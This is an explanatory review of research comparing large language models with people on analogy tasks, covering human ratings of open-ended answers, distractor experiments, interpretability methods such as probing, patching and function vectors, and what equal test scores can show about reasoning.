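*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used people's ratings to judge responses, whereas the earlier comparisons had official answers. Six models and several hundred people completed 846 four-term analogies in their own words. Another 390 people then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the completions for 588 of these analogies kept the relation. Five of the six models got a higher average rating than people, by at most 0.18 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers.

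### No answer key

One item is "enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?". An enigma causes puzzlement, and an explosion causes shock, chaos, damage and noise. If the answer key listed only one word, a marker would have to reject good answers.

Test makers ran into this problem decades ago. Ward, Dworkin and Carlson (1986), in *Keylist Items for the Measurement of Verbal Aptitude*, tried a format in which test-takers thought of an answer, looked it up in a long list and wrote down its number. A machine could mark the answers, but only if the test makers had first agreed which words to accept, and experienced test developers fell far short of that agreement.

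Producing an answer is also harder than recognising one, because a solver who sees the options only has to tell the right one from the wrong ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on hard mathematics questions with and without options. The model scored much higher with options. In 85 per cent of the cases where the two results differed, it picked the right option for a question it couldn't answer without them.

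A harder format may still measure the same ability. *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests GREB* (Ward, 1981) found that multiple-choice and open versions of antonym and sentence-completion tests measured essentially the same thing in people. Open-ended analogies were the one possible exception, and time pressure may have caused the difference.

People may also be better at judging analogies than at producing them. According to *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994), shared structure matters most when people compare two things they already have in mind, but surface likeness matters more in what they recall. Someone completing an analogy has to search memory for a fourth word, while a rater compares two finished pairs.

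### Who answered and who rated

The human answers come from *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020), which recruited 486 people through Mechanical Turk and collected about 30 answers to each item. Liu and colleagues later had people rate 588 of these items, all answered by the largest group, 308 people who each completed 60 analogies for $1.50. Answering took about 15 minutes, or 15 seconds per analogy, and this part of the 2020 study had no attention checks.

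Liu and colleagues asked each model every question 40 times, ten times with each of four wordings. Raters then saw complete analogies and judged how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). Each analogy got eight to ten ratings. The researchers excluded the 13 per cent of raters who failed most of the attention checks.

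They also left out answers that only one person or only one model had given. This probably removed some of the worst human answers, including careless ones. When they averaged the ratings, an answer that ten people had given counted ten times.

### A small lead

The table shows the models' results. The last column, explained below, measures how closely a model's answers resembled people's, with a maximum of 1.

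| Model | Rating compared with people, all answers | Most common answers only | Similarity to human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 | no clear difference | 0.825 |
| o4-mini | +0.17 | no clear difference | 0.824 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 | no clear difference | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | no clear difference | 0.817 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3-32B | no clear difference | −0.10 | 0.797 |

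GPT-5-mini's lead of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.22), but it is small. On the same scale, word pairs in Peterson and colleagues' study averaged 5.01 when they had the same specific relation and 2.70 when their relations were quite different. The lead is about 8 per cent of that difference.

Of the 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 scored higher than every human answer to the same item. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, for example, the models' answer "shock" scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. For diary:person::crown:?, the models' "monarch" scored 4.00 and the best human answer, "king", scored 3.50.

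But single items like these are weak evidence. If ratings of an analogy typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of nine ratings has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. "Shock" and "monarch" are well within that margin, and some of the 217 answers must have scored higher by luck. Averages over hundreds of items are much more reliable.

### The average answer and the most common one

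People gave a wider range of answers than the models did. The most common answer to an item made up 64 per cent of people's answers on average, compared with 85 per cent of the models'. The rest of the human answers included many different ones that few people gave, and many of them were weak.

That difference alone could produce the models' lead. Suppose that people's and models' most common answers both rate 5.3, and that all other answers rate 4.5. The averages are then

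people: 0.64 × 5.3 + 0.36 × 4.5 = 5.01

models: 0.85 × 5.3 + 0.15 × 4.5 = 5.18

The models score 0.17 points higher than people because they give their most common answer more often. Neither their most common answers nor their other answers are better than people's.

Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing only the most common answers. No model did clearly better than people, and Gemma and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse. So a model can score higher than the human average without scoring higher than the answer people give most often.

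The models' shorter tail is partly due to a common setting the researchers used for the four open models, which stops a model from choosing its least probable words. They acknowledge that this removes some unusual answers. The setting can't explain the whole lead, because the two OpenAI models ran on the company's default settings and had the largest leads.

Matching people's most common answers is still a considerable achievement, because few individuals could do it on every item. Before any filtering, an average of only 47 per cent of people gave the most common answer to an item. That answer is a kind of majority vote, and someone who always gave it would probably get a better average rating than most of the people who voted. The models may therefore be better than a typical person, but we would need an average rating for each person to find out.

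### Do models give the same answers as people?

Liu and colleagues compared the answers themselves using the GloVe word embeddings that Ushio and colleagues had also tested. For each item, they averaged the embeddings of all the human answers, giving common answers more weight, and did the same for each model. They then took the cosine between the human average and each model's average. GPT-5-mini came closest to people, at 0.825. The cosine between two random halves of the human answers was 0.898.

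The models' answers therefore resemble people's less than one half of the human sample resembles the other. But this compares one model with a crowd, and a single person might do no better. Suppose that 60 per cent of people answer X and 40 per cent answer Y, and that the two words are unrelated, so we can write them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The crowd's average is (0.6, 0.4). Two large halves of the crowd would have nearly the same average, and so a cosine close to 1. A person who answered X every time would have a cosine with the crowd of only

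0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.83

That person's answer is just as human as anyone else's. The models also gave mostly the same answer each time, which would make them less similar to the crowd even if that answer were the most popular one among people.

Repetition explains only some of the differences between people's and models' answers. For diary:person::biography:?, people tended to answer "author" and models "subject". Both answers fit, because a person writes a diary and is also its subject. For infancy:cradle::childhood:?, people named things to sleep in, such as a bunk bed, while models named things to play on, such as a swing. For both types of relation, the models' answers clearly differed from people's but got about the same ratings.

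### The parallelogram

To explain why raters preferred some answers to others, Liu and colleagues turned to an idea from Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*. If words are points in a space, the relation between A and B is the step that leads from one to the other. Taking the same step from C should lead to D:

D ≈ B − A + C

The 1973 paper illustrates this with family terms. Each has three coordinates, which amount to generation, line of descent and sex. "Son" is (0, 0, 0), "daughter" is (0, 0, 1) and "uncle" is (1, 1, 0). For son:daughter::uncle:?, the calculation is

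(0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1)

which is the point for "aunt". The four points form a parallelogram. "Nephew" is exactly as close to "uncle" as "aunt" is, so a solver who looked only for a word close to C couldn't choose between them.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested the idea on animal names, using positions based on people's judgments of how different the animals were. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 analogies, and 71 per cent of their first choices went to the animal nearest the predicted point. But because the students chose from given options, the result gives little evidence of how people produce answers.

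When people had to produce answers, the parallelogram did less well. Peterson and colleagues found that it predicted the most common answer fairly well, but a simpler rule that ranked words by their similarity to C, ignoring A and B, better predicted the whole range of answers. Rogers, Drozd and Li, in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, had already objected that the parallelogram calculation depends on how similar the words are.

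The models' answers were easier to predict than people's, both with the parallelogram and with the simpler rule based on similarity to C. The 0.1 per cent of words that the parallelogram ranked highest (about 2,200 words) included 86 per cent of the models' answers and 78 per cent of people's. The equivalent list based on similarity to C included 89 per cent of the models' answers and 84 per cent of people's.

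The ratings are clearer evidence for the parallelogram. The models' lead tended to be larger on items where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did. It was slightly smaller where their answers were closer to C, so the lead doesn't seem to come from association. The lead was also larger where the models used rarer words, and this effect was almost as strong as that of the parallelogram fit.

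From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people consider a good analogy, and that it failed in earlier work partly because people are not very good at producing such analogies. The evidence supports a modest version of this conclusion. The correlation between an answer's fit to the parallelogram and its rating was only 0.16 or 0.19, depending on the measure of fit, so fit accounts for about 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each answer had few raters.

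The researchers also retrained the word embeddings to form better parallelograms, which raised the lower correlation to 0.24. They consider this their strongest evidence that raters respond to the geometry itself. But the retraining used 4,422 word pairs sorted by relation, so it also gave the embeddings new information about relations. That information might have improved the predictions even if the parallelogram is the wrong description. A language model had suggested most of the pairs, which may have helped predict other language models' answers, though the researchers removed every pair that appeared in the answers under study.

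They do not claim that models compute their answers this way. The formula could describe good answers even if the models used another method to produce them. Word representations taken from inside the four open models predicted the ratings less well than GloVe did.

### What raters' preferences can establish

American adults who saw both word pairs rated the relation as slightly better preserved, on average, in most models' answers than in people's. These ratings are useful evidence for a task with no answer key, but they don't establish whether an answer is correct, since raters may miss a relation that it preserves.

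Liu and colleagues think that the study underestimates the models because raters favor the most obvious reading of a relation. For example, raters preferred biography:author to biography:subject, although both match diary:person. Liu and colleagues may be right, but raters' preferences could also have raised the models' ratings. Raters tended to prefer rarer words, perhaps because those words were more precise or sounded cleverer. The parallelogram still predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for word frequency, but a preference for rare words could explain part of the models' lead.

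Ratings also depend on the order in which people see the pairs. When Peterson and colleagues showed people angry:smile followed by exhausted:run, the average rating was 4.76. In the opposite order, it was 2.36. In the first order, the pairs seem to match, since anger puts people off smiling and exhaustion puts them off running. Someone who sees exhausted:run first may think instead that running makes a person exhausted, but smiling doesn't make a person angry. This was an extreme case, but order made a detectable difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. The ratings therefore partly measure which relation people notice first.

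Ratings can also depend on when they are made. For everest:mountain::charles:?, people answered "prince", which was right when they took the test but would look like a mistake to someone rating it in 2026.

The ratings also don't show why people produced so many weak answers. They may have been unable to think of better ones or may have hurried through 60 analogies for $1.50. If they hurried, the human average understates their competence, and a model's lead over it partly reflects how little effort the task encouraged. The ratings also don't prove that people recognize better answers than they produce, because different people wrote and rated the answers. Researchers could test both points by giving people more time and a reward for good answers, then asking them to rate their own answers alongside the models'.

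## Distractor tests and measurements inside the models

Ratings and accuracy are based on finished answers, and two solvers can reach the same answer by different methods. Researchers can learn more about those methods by altering a problem and seeing whose answers change. With a model, they can also inspect the numbers it computes before it answers.

### From words to symbols

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to transfer relations between words to strings of symbols. In the standard version of one problem, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c, and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because an oval is a stretched circle, just as a rectangle is a stretched square, and the stretched shapes get lowercase letters.

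The researchers then altered the problems in several ways:

| Version | What the solver sees |
|---|---|
| Standard | square → C C C, rectangle → c c c, circle → C C, oval → ? |
| Reordered | rectangle → c c c, circle → C C, square → C C C, oval → ? |
| Extra row | the standard rows plus an irrelevant one, pillow → A P |
| Symbols only | C C C, c c c, C C, ? |
| Random words | banana → C C C, fireplace → c c c, bean → C C, plug → ? |
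| Random last word | the standard rows, but with "lime" in place of "oval" |

They gave these and a few other versions to 132 students, mostly undergraduates at Brown University. Each student solved four problems from a single version and saw the right answer after each one. The models had the earlier problems and answers in their prompts. Four of the seven models did poorly, so the comparison mainly covers GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B, which date from 2023 and 2024.

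On the standard version, none of these three differed significantly from the students. But only 18 students took it, and GPT-4's estimated odds of a right answer were 0.46 times theirs. If the students got 80 per cent right, GPT-4 would have got 65 per cent, so scores described as a "match" could still differ considerably.

Reordering the rows didn't hurt the students, but all three models did much worse, and Claude's odds of a right answer were about a sixth of the students'. A new order shouldn't trouble a solver that had worked out the rule about stretched shapes, but it might trouble one that continues the pattern in the symbols, because the standard order makes that pattern easy to see. The students and GPT-4 got about 90 per cent right with the symbols alone, so a right answer to the standard version is weak evidence that the solver used the words.

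The extra row lowered the scores of the students and all three models by about 25 points each. Random words hurt the models much more than the students. Compared with the standard version, the students lost about 15 points, Claude about 50 and GPT-4 about 60, though both models could solve the problems when there were no words at all. Musker and colleagues conclude that people notice when the words don't help and ignore them, while models can't easily do this. Only 14 students saw random words, including six who got them in a different order, but the difference is large.

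The students were also misled when only the last word was out of place. They scored about 50 points lower than with symbols alone, roughly the same drop as Claude's. People seem to need a clear sign that the words are irrelevant before they ignore them.

In another version, solvers needed the words to narrow down the answer. For example, "torso" goes with V, "shirt" with V # V and "head" with M, and the solver has to find the symbols for "hat". The answer is M # M, but someone who looked only at the symbols would have to choose among four reasonable answers, with a 25 per cent chance of being right. The students and Claude got about 70 per cent right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35 per cent. This is good evidence that Claude used the relations between the words.

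A second experiment, with 62 other students, used symbols to stand for properties of a word. A horse might be four asterisks and an ant six exclamation marks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and the type of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal. Claude did not differ significantly from the students in any of the four versions. GPT-4 got about 70 per cent right, against the students' 40, when it had to combine two properties without numbers, but only 20 to 30 per cent when the number of symbols stood for a quantity such as legs. The researchers attributed the low scores to poor counting, as Webb and colleagues did for reordered alphabets. A simpler check gave this explanation some support, because GPT-4 also got the number of symbols wrong when it didn't have to relate them to a property.

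Musker and colleagues conclude that models show one way analogical reasoning could arise, but probably not the way it works in people. The tests with reordered rows and random words support the claim about people, because they show that the two methods differ in some way, but they don't show what either method is.

### Three techniques

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers with eight heads each, or 208 heads in all.

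Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. A researcher might record the activations for a thousand word pairs, half of them opposites, and train the classifier to tell which pairs are opposites. If it succeeds on new pairs, the activations contain information that distinguishes opposites from other pairs, but the model may never use that information to produce an answer.

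Patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes another prompt. For instance, the first prompt could be "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and the second "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", where the examples no longer show a relation. The effect of a head is

effect = P("dirty" with the patch) − P("dirty" without it)

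If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.30 (made-up numbers), the effect is 0.28, and the head's output helped cause the answer. That output might carry the relation, the format of the prompt or the answer itself. Patching alone doesn't show which, and only a careful choice of prompts can rule some of these out. Researchers also switch heads off (ablation) to test whether the model can answer without them.

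The third technique extracts a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for a relation. Researchers use patching to find the heads with the largest effects, average each head's output over many prompts with the same relation, and add up the averages to get a function vector. If they add the function vector for opposites to a model's activations while it processes just "fast:", the model may answer "slow". Such an answer shows that the vector can cause the model to apply the relation, but the vector may also contain other information.

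### What a probe can pick up by mistake

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with ordinary prompting on two ranking tasks. In one, the solver ranks stories by how well they match the message of a given story, such as that hardship makes people stronger. In the other, the solver looks for phrases that mirror each other in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened".

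They scored the rankings by average precision. For each correct item, they calculated the share of items ranked at or above it that were correct, then averaged these shares. A ranking that puts all the correct items first scores 1. If the two correct items come first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75.

For the sermons, probes on small Llama 3 models scored about 0.93, but the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted. This gap is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title than it looks, because mirrored phrases tend to be close together in the text, and a method that used only the distance between them scored 0.98. The probe may therefore have relied mainly on position, a clue the prompted models didn't have because they got the candidates in random order.

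The probes and the prompted Llama models both scored about 0.35 on the stories, which are closer to the analogies in other studies. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when prompted. The small models' poor performance on the stories is therefore weak evidence about stronger models, whose activations the researchers did not examine.

A probe in Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), *The Curious Case of Analogies*, has a similar weakness. The researchers trained it to tell whether a story was analogous to another or merely shared many of its nouns. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B, it was right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They concluded that the model represents the structure of the analogy. But the wrong stories shared nouns with the original and the analogous ones mostly didn't, so the probe could have succeeded just by detecting repeated nouns.

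Their other measure is less open to this objection. It counts pairs of tokens, one from each story, that are each other's closest match. When Qwen answered correctly, the analogous story usually had more of these pairs with the original than the distractor did, although it shared fewer words with the original. When Qwen answered wrongly, the distractor tended to have more. Alignment between the stories was therefore associated with success, but without an intervention, the researchers can't tell whether it caused the answers.

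### A stable "opposite" but no stable "next"

If a model has a general representation of a relation, that representation should be similar whatever form the question takes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They presented opposites and categories (such as table → furniture) as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions.

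Function vectors failed this test. The vectors for multiple-choice questions resembled one another whether the relation was opposites or categories, and differed from those for open questions about the same relation. The researchers then compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and re-ranked the heads by how well the similarity of the outputs predicted whether the two prompts shared a relation. They added up the outputs of the top three heads to get what they called a concept vector.

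Concept vectors were much more stable. For the same relation, their average similarity was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They sometimes represented the right relation even when the model answered wrongly.

The researchers found nothing similar for "previous" and "next". They tested both relations on familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and on invented rows where the task was to find the letter or word before or after an asterisk. The best head scored 0.75 for the verbal relations, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" or "next". The larger model still got 98 per cent right on the familiar lists and 62 per cent on the invented rows, so it could often find the next item without a shared representation of "next" that the researchers could detect.

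The researchers connect this to Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string puzzles. With only 20 prompts per alphabet, the larger Llama got seven right in the usual alphabet, two with two letters moved, and none with ten or 20 moved. A missing concept of "next" could explain the drop, but so could other weaknesses, because the model did badly even in the usual alphabet. The method also detects only representations that show up as similar directions, and the researchers acknowledge that Llama might represent "next" in a more complicated way.

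The group's follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), tested seven relations, including causes, synonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. It again ranked the heads separately by their effect on answers, measured by patching, and by how stably they represented the relations. The two top-20 lists shared at most four heads in any model, and none in the largest Llama, so the heads with the most stable representations were mostly not the ones that most affected the answers.

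They also added function vectors and concept vectors to prompts that mixed opposites with translations into French. For the query "salty", a function vector taken from open English questions made "sweet" 56 percentage points more likely. A function vector taken from French questions instead made fragments of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely. Concept vectors made "sweet" 35 to 54 percentage points more likely, whichever format they came from.

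Concept vectors can influence an answer, but apparently only when the prompt already contains the relation. Without examples in the prompt, the larger Llama answered correctly 58 per cent of the time with the 2025 study's function vectors and 2 per cent of the time with its concept vectors. The researchers conclude that models form abstract relations but solve these tasks mainly with components that also depend on the format.

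### Where an analogy fails

Lee and colleagues also studied four-term analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to …", using Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They kept an analogy only if the model could complete both "The author of *Persuasion* is" and "The author of *1984* is", so that a wrong answer would not simply reflect missing knowledge. They also removed analogies the model could solve without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair. This is stricter than the C-only filter Johnson and colleagues used with the Dutch items. For each model, they took 500 analogies it got right and 500 it got wrong.

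Performance dropped noticeably when the researchers blocked the flow of information from "Jane Austen" or "1984" to the end of the prompt in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from "*Persuasion*" had little effect, probably because the model had already combined "*Persuasion*" with "Jane Austen" by then.

To find out what these activations contained, the researchers inserted them into another prompt that led the model to describe them. The descriptions usually included facts about the author or book whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but they named the relation, such as "author of", much less often when the model had got the analogy wrong.

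The researchers then tried to correct the wrong answers. They first replaced the A:B pair with one from an analogy the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the activation at B ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the word "as".

| Model | Errors fixed by a new first pair (%) | Further errors fixed by patching (%) | Errors fixed in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 17.5 | 49.8 |
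| Gemma-7B | 38.4 | 23.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6 | 19.7 | 55.3 |

All three columns are shares of the original errors. For Gemma, the first step left 61.6 per cent of them uncorrected, and patching fixed 38.1 per cent of those, or 23.5 per cent of the original total. The patching result suggests that the model sometimes had the information it needed at B but failed to pass it on.

These repairs covered only three relations: authors, composers and official languages. The patching figures come from the best-performing combination of layers, so they are probably somewhat higher than a combination chosen in advance would give. Lee and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, find it fairly easy to apply a relation once they have identified it. They base this on earlier research and did not test people on these analogies.

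### A circuit for simple rules

The most detailed account of how a model applies a relation comes from a much simpler task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B three-word groups, each made from two unrelated words. The third word repeated the first under the ABA rule, as in "lamp fish lamp", and the second under the ABB rule. After two examples of a rule, the model had to complete a third group, such as "cup tree …", and it did so correctly 95 per cent of the time. Since the words are arbitrary, associations between them can't provide the answer.

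The researchers proposed that the model works in three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers mark each word's role, A or B, by comparing it with the other words in its group.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished group.

To test the first stage, the researchers compared prompts containing groups like "lamp fish lamp" and "fish lamp lamp". Both groups end in "lamp", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. They copied the activations at the last word from the second kind of prompt into the first, and measured how far the answer shifted from "cup" towards "tree". The copied activations must have carried something about the role, because the word was the same.

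The researchers found a separate group of heads for each stage. When they switched off the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same effect. This is strong evidence that Llama uses these heads for this task. But activations in the first two stages also carried some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

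Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Gemma got 17 per cent of ABA problems right with one example in the prompt and 99 per cent with ten. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but their effects grew up to eightfold. Wessel then copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none.

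| Examples in the prompt | Intervention in Gemma | ABA answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | none | 17 |
| One | copy the third stage | 67 |
| One | copy all three stages | 88 |
| None | none | 1 |
| None | copy the third stage | 18 |
| None | copy the second and third stages | 56 |
| None | add a function vector | 86 |
| None | add a function vector, switch off the third stage | 13 |

A prompt without examples gives no reason to prefer ABA, so the 1 per cent is not a failure. The same two words led to an ABA or an ABB answer depending on where the copied activations came from. The last row shows that the function vector works largely through the third stage.

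Wessel concludes that the circuit exists before the model receives any examples, and that examples strengthen its signal. If so, a low score may mean that a prompt didn't activate a mechanism the model has. But the copied activations came from runs in which Gemma had already inferred the rule. The jump from 17 to 88 per cent shows that Gemma can apply a rule supplied to it, which is easier than inferring the rule from one example.

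Some of the copied activations might also have carried the answer itself. Wessel checked for this by copying the second stage from prompts with completely different words. Llama's score rose from 60 to 83 per cent, just as it did when the words were the same. With different words, the improvement was only about two-thirds as large in Gemma and half as large in Qwen, so their second stage seems more closely tied to particular words.

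Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same rules from scratch. To find out whether a network represented roles, they took the activation z at the last word of the example, subtracted the average for role A and added the average for role B:

new z = z − average for A + average for B

They also did the reverse and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. Networks trained on two rules with only 100 different words solved 95 per cent of new problems, but their answers switched 5 per cent of the time. With ten rules, the answers switched 95 per cent of the time. Much longer training on two rules also raised the switching rate sharply. So networks with the same design and similar accuracy can differ in whether they represent roles this way.

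Training networks on words whose roles never changed produced a similar result. The networks solved almost all ordinary problems, but the intervention hardly ever changed their answers. When the researchers reversed the roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a larger one still succeeded. The networks that did represent roles had only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the rule differently. Training can therefore produce more than one mechanism even for this simple task.

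### Used, or tied to the familiar?

One reading of these studies is that models have relational structure inside them and use it. The ABA experiments support this best, because the researchers chose prompts that separate a word from its role and then changed the answers by changing the role. Another reading is that this structure is partial and depends on familiar content and formats. The evidence for this includes the missing "next", the function vectors that favored brackets, and the relations that Lee and colleagues' models failed to pass on.

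The researchers' earlier positions may have influenced how they interpreted the results. Taylor Webb, who led the GPT-3 study and defended its conclusions, is an author of both *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms* and the study of small networks. Claire Stevenson, who led the comparison with eight-year-olds, is an author of both papers on concept vectors.

Yang and colleagues and Opiełka and colleagues disagree more in their conclusions than in their data. Yang and colleagues found that the heads in their second stage were largely the ones that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. The second stage is general in that it works with arbitrary words. But Yang and colleagues used only one prompt layout, and Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change with the format. A mechanism could well apply to any words and still depend on the question's format.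 That would also fit Musker and colleagues' finding that models had trouble with reordered rows, though nobody has measured activations on those problems.

The best-supported conclusion is that some models use relational structure for simple rules and common relations, but that this structure is less general than a person's grasp of "opposite" or "next" seems to be. The comparison with people is an assumption, because none of these studies measured people's representations.

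It is also unclear how far the conclusion extends beyond the models that researchers could examine:

| Study | Models examined internally | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 70B (main results) | ABA and ABB |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | word relations, previous and next |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B | seven word relations |
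| Lee and colleagues | Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 models, 7B to 14B | four-term analogies, stories |
| McGovern and colleagues | Llama 3 models, 1B to 8B | stories, mirrored phrases |
| Wessel | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B | ABA and ABB |
| Li and Webb | small networks trained for the study | ABA and ABB, linking names to attributes |

All the ready-made models in the table are open, so anyone can download them and record their activations. The B stands for billions of parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. The highest scores on the reordered alphabets and the story rankings came from closed models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, which outside researchers can only prompt. Those models may use the same mechanisms more reliably, or different ones.

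## When equal scores support a claim about reasoning

Claims about how the strongest models reason therefore still rest mainly on test scores. The table lists the main comparisons roughly by date. Its contamination ratings are approximate judgments based on where the test items came from and how long they have been public.

| Comparison | Did people take the same items? | Human figure | Answer format | Help | Control for association | Contamination risk | Latest model (year of study) |
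|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT items | no | estimate from exam statistics | choose from five pairs | people: unknown preparation; GPT-3: solved examples in some runs | wrong options that defeat simple shortcuts | high | GPT-3 (2020) |
| School worksheets | no | grade label | choose from three to five pairs | models: scoring settings tuned on a tenth of the items | part of each answer hidden, models only | high | RoBERTa (2021) |
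| Four tests for students | yes, except the SAT items | students tested for the study; older data for verbal analogies | mixed | students: instructions and an example on matrices; GPT-3: neither | tempting wrong options on some tests | low for matrices, higher for the rest | GPT-3, and GPT-4 on stories (2023) |
| Words and symbols | yes | 132 students | produce symbols | both: answers to earlier problems | words changed or removed, for both | low | Claude 3 Opus (2024) |
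| Dutch platform | yes | children's ratings; 120 adults | choose from five words | children: practice, but a time limit; models: no time limit | A and B hidden, for models and adults | moderate | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) |
| Reordered alphabets | yes, except for GPT-5.4 | students and online participants | produce letters | people: practice in some studies; GPT-4: code in one | not needed, as there are no words to associate | low at first, higher since 2024 | GPT-5.4 (2026) |
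| Eight-year-olds and symbols | yes | 42 children, 62 adults | produce characters | children: spoken instructions; models: best of five wordings, but ten tokens | not needed | low | GPT-4o (2026) |
| Open-ended analogies | yes | paid online participants | produce a word, which others rate | people: about 15 seconds an item; models: four wordings | closeness to C measured, for both | moderate | GPT-5-mini (2026) |

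The human comparison figures get better over time, but the one used for GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the table, was taken from another source. No row compares a leading model of late 2026 with people tested alongside it.

The three comparisons that use only multiple choice also took their items from existing educational material. A solver can answer such items by association or from memory, so these comparisons are where the two main alternatives to reasoning are hardest to rule out. Only the Dutch study and the one with words and symbols gave both people and models a version with part of the problem hidden or changed. People and models also received different help in almost every row, sometimes in the models' favor and sometimes in people's.

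### From a score to a method

The usual argument is that people have to map relations to do well on the test, the model does as well as people, and therefore the model maps relations too. The first premise covers only people, so even if the human score is sound, the conclusion follows only if no other method could reach the same score. In 2004, a program that counted phrases already matched the estimated SAT average.

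*Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) gives 14 recommendations for testing models on cognitive tasks, including not to assume that models solve a task as people do. Its main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test that asks what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase, but if "it" is too large, "it" is the trophy. The test's designers expected solvers to need knowledge of the world. They warned against items that can be solved from the link between two words, such as "racecar" and "fast" in a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast.

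By 2020, language models scored over 90 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, but more than a tenth of the original items turned out to be solvable by simple association. When researchers built a larger set and filtered out such items, the models' scores fell substantially. Another group removed the first half of each sentence, which should leave no reason to prefer either answer, and the models still beat chance.

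Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, shows what a score is worth:

odds after the test = odds before × P(score if it maps relations) / P(score if it uses another method)

Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to map relations or follow associations. To judge what its score shows, they can divide the probability of that score under mapping by its probability under association. If both methods are equally likely to produce the score, the fraction is 1 and the person learns nothing about which method the model uses. If mapping would often produce the score but association rarely would, the fraction is large and the score strongly supports mapping.

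Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, show that a program can match people's average scores on a personality test by giving the same answer to every statement. On a test scored from 1 to 5, people's averages lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. The test reverses the scores for some statements, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against being outgoing. If it reverses half of them, a program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3, which is within the range of people's averages.

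Sühr and colleagues want tests that a theory could easily fail if it were wrong. An analogy test meets this standard better than a personality test because random answers score badly, but a good score counts only against the theory that the model is guessing.

### Two solvers with 76 per cent

Consider two imaginary solvers taking a test of 100 analogies with five options each. Solver X finds and applies the right relation on 70 items and guesses on the other 30:

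0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76

Solver Y picks the option most strongly associated with C, without using A or B. That option happens to be correct on 76 items.

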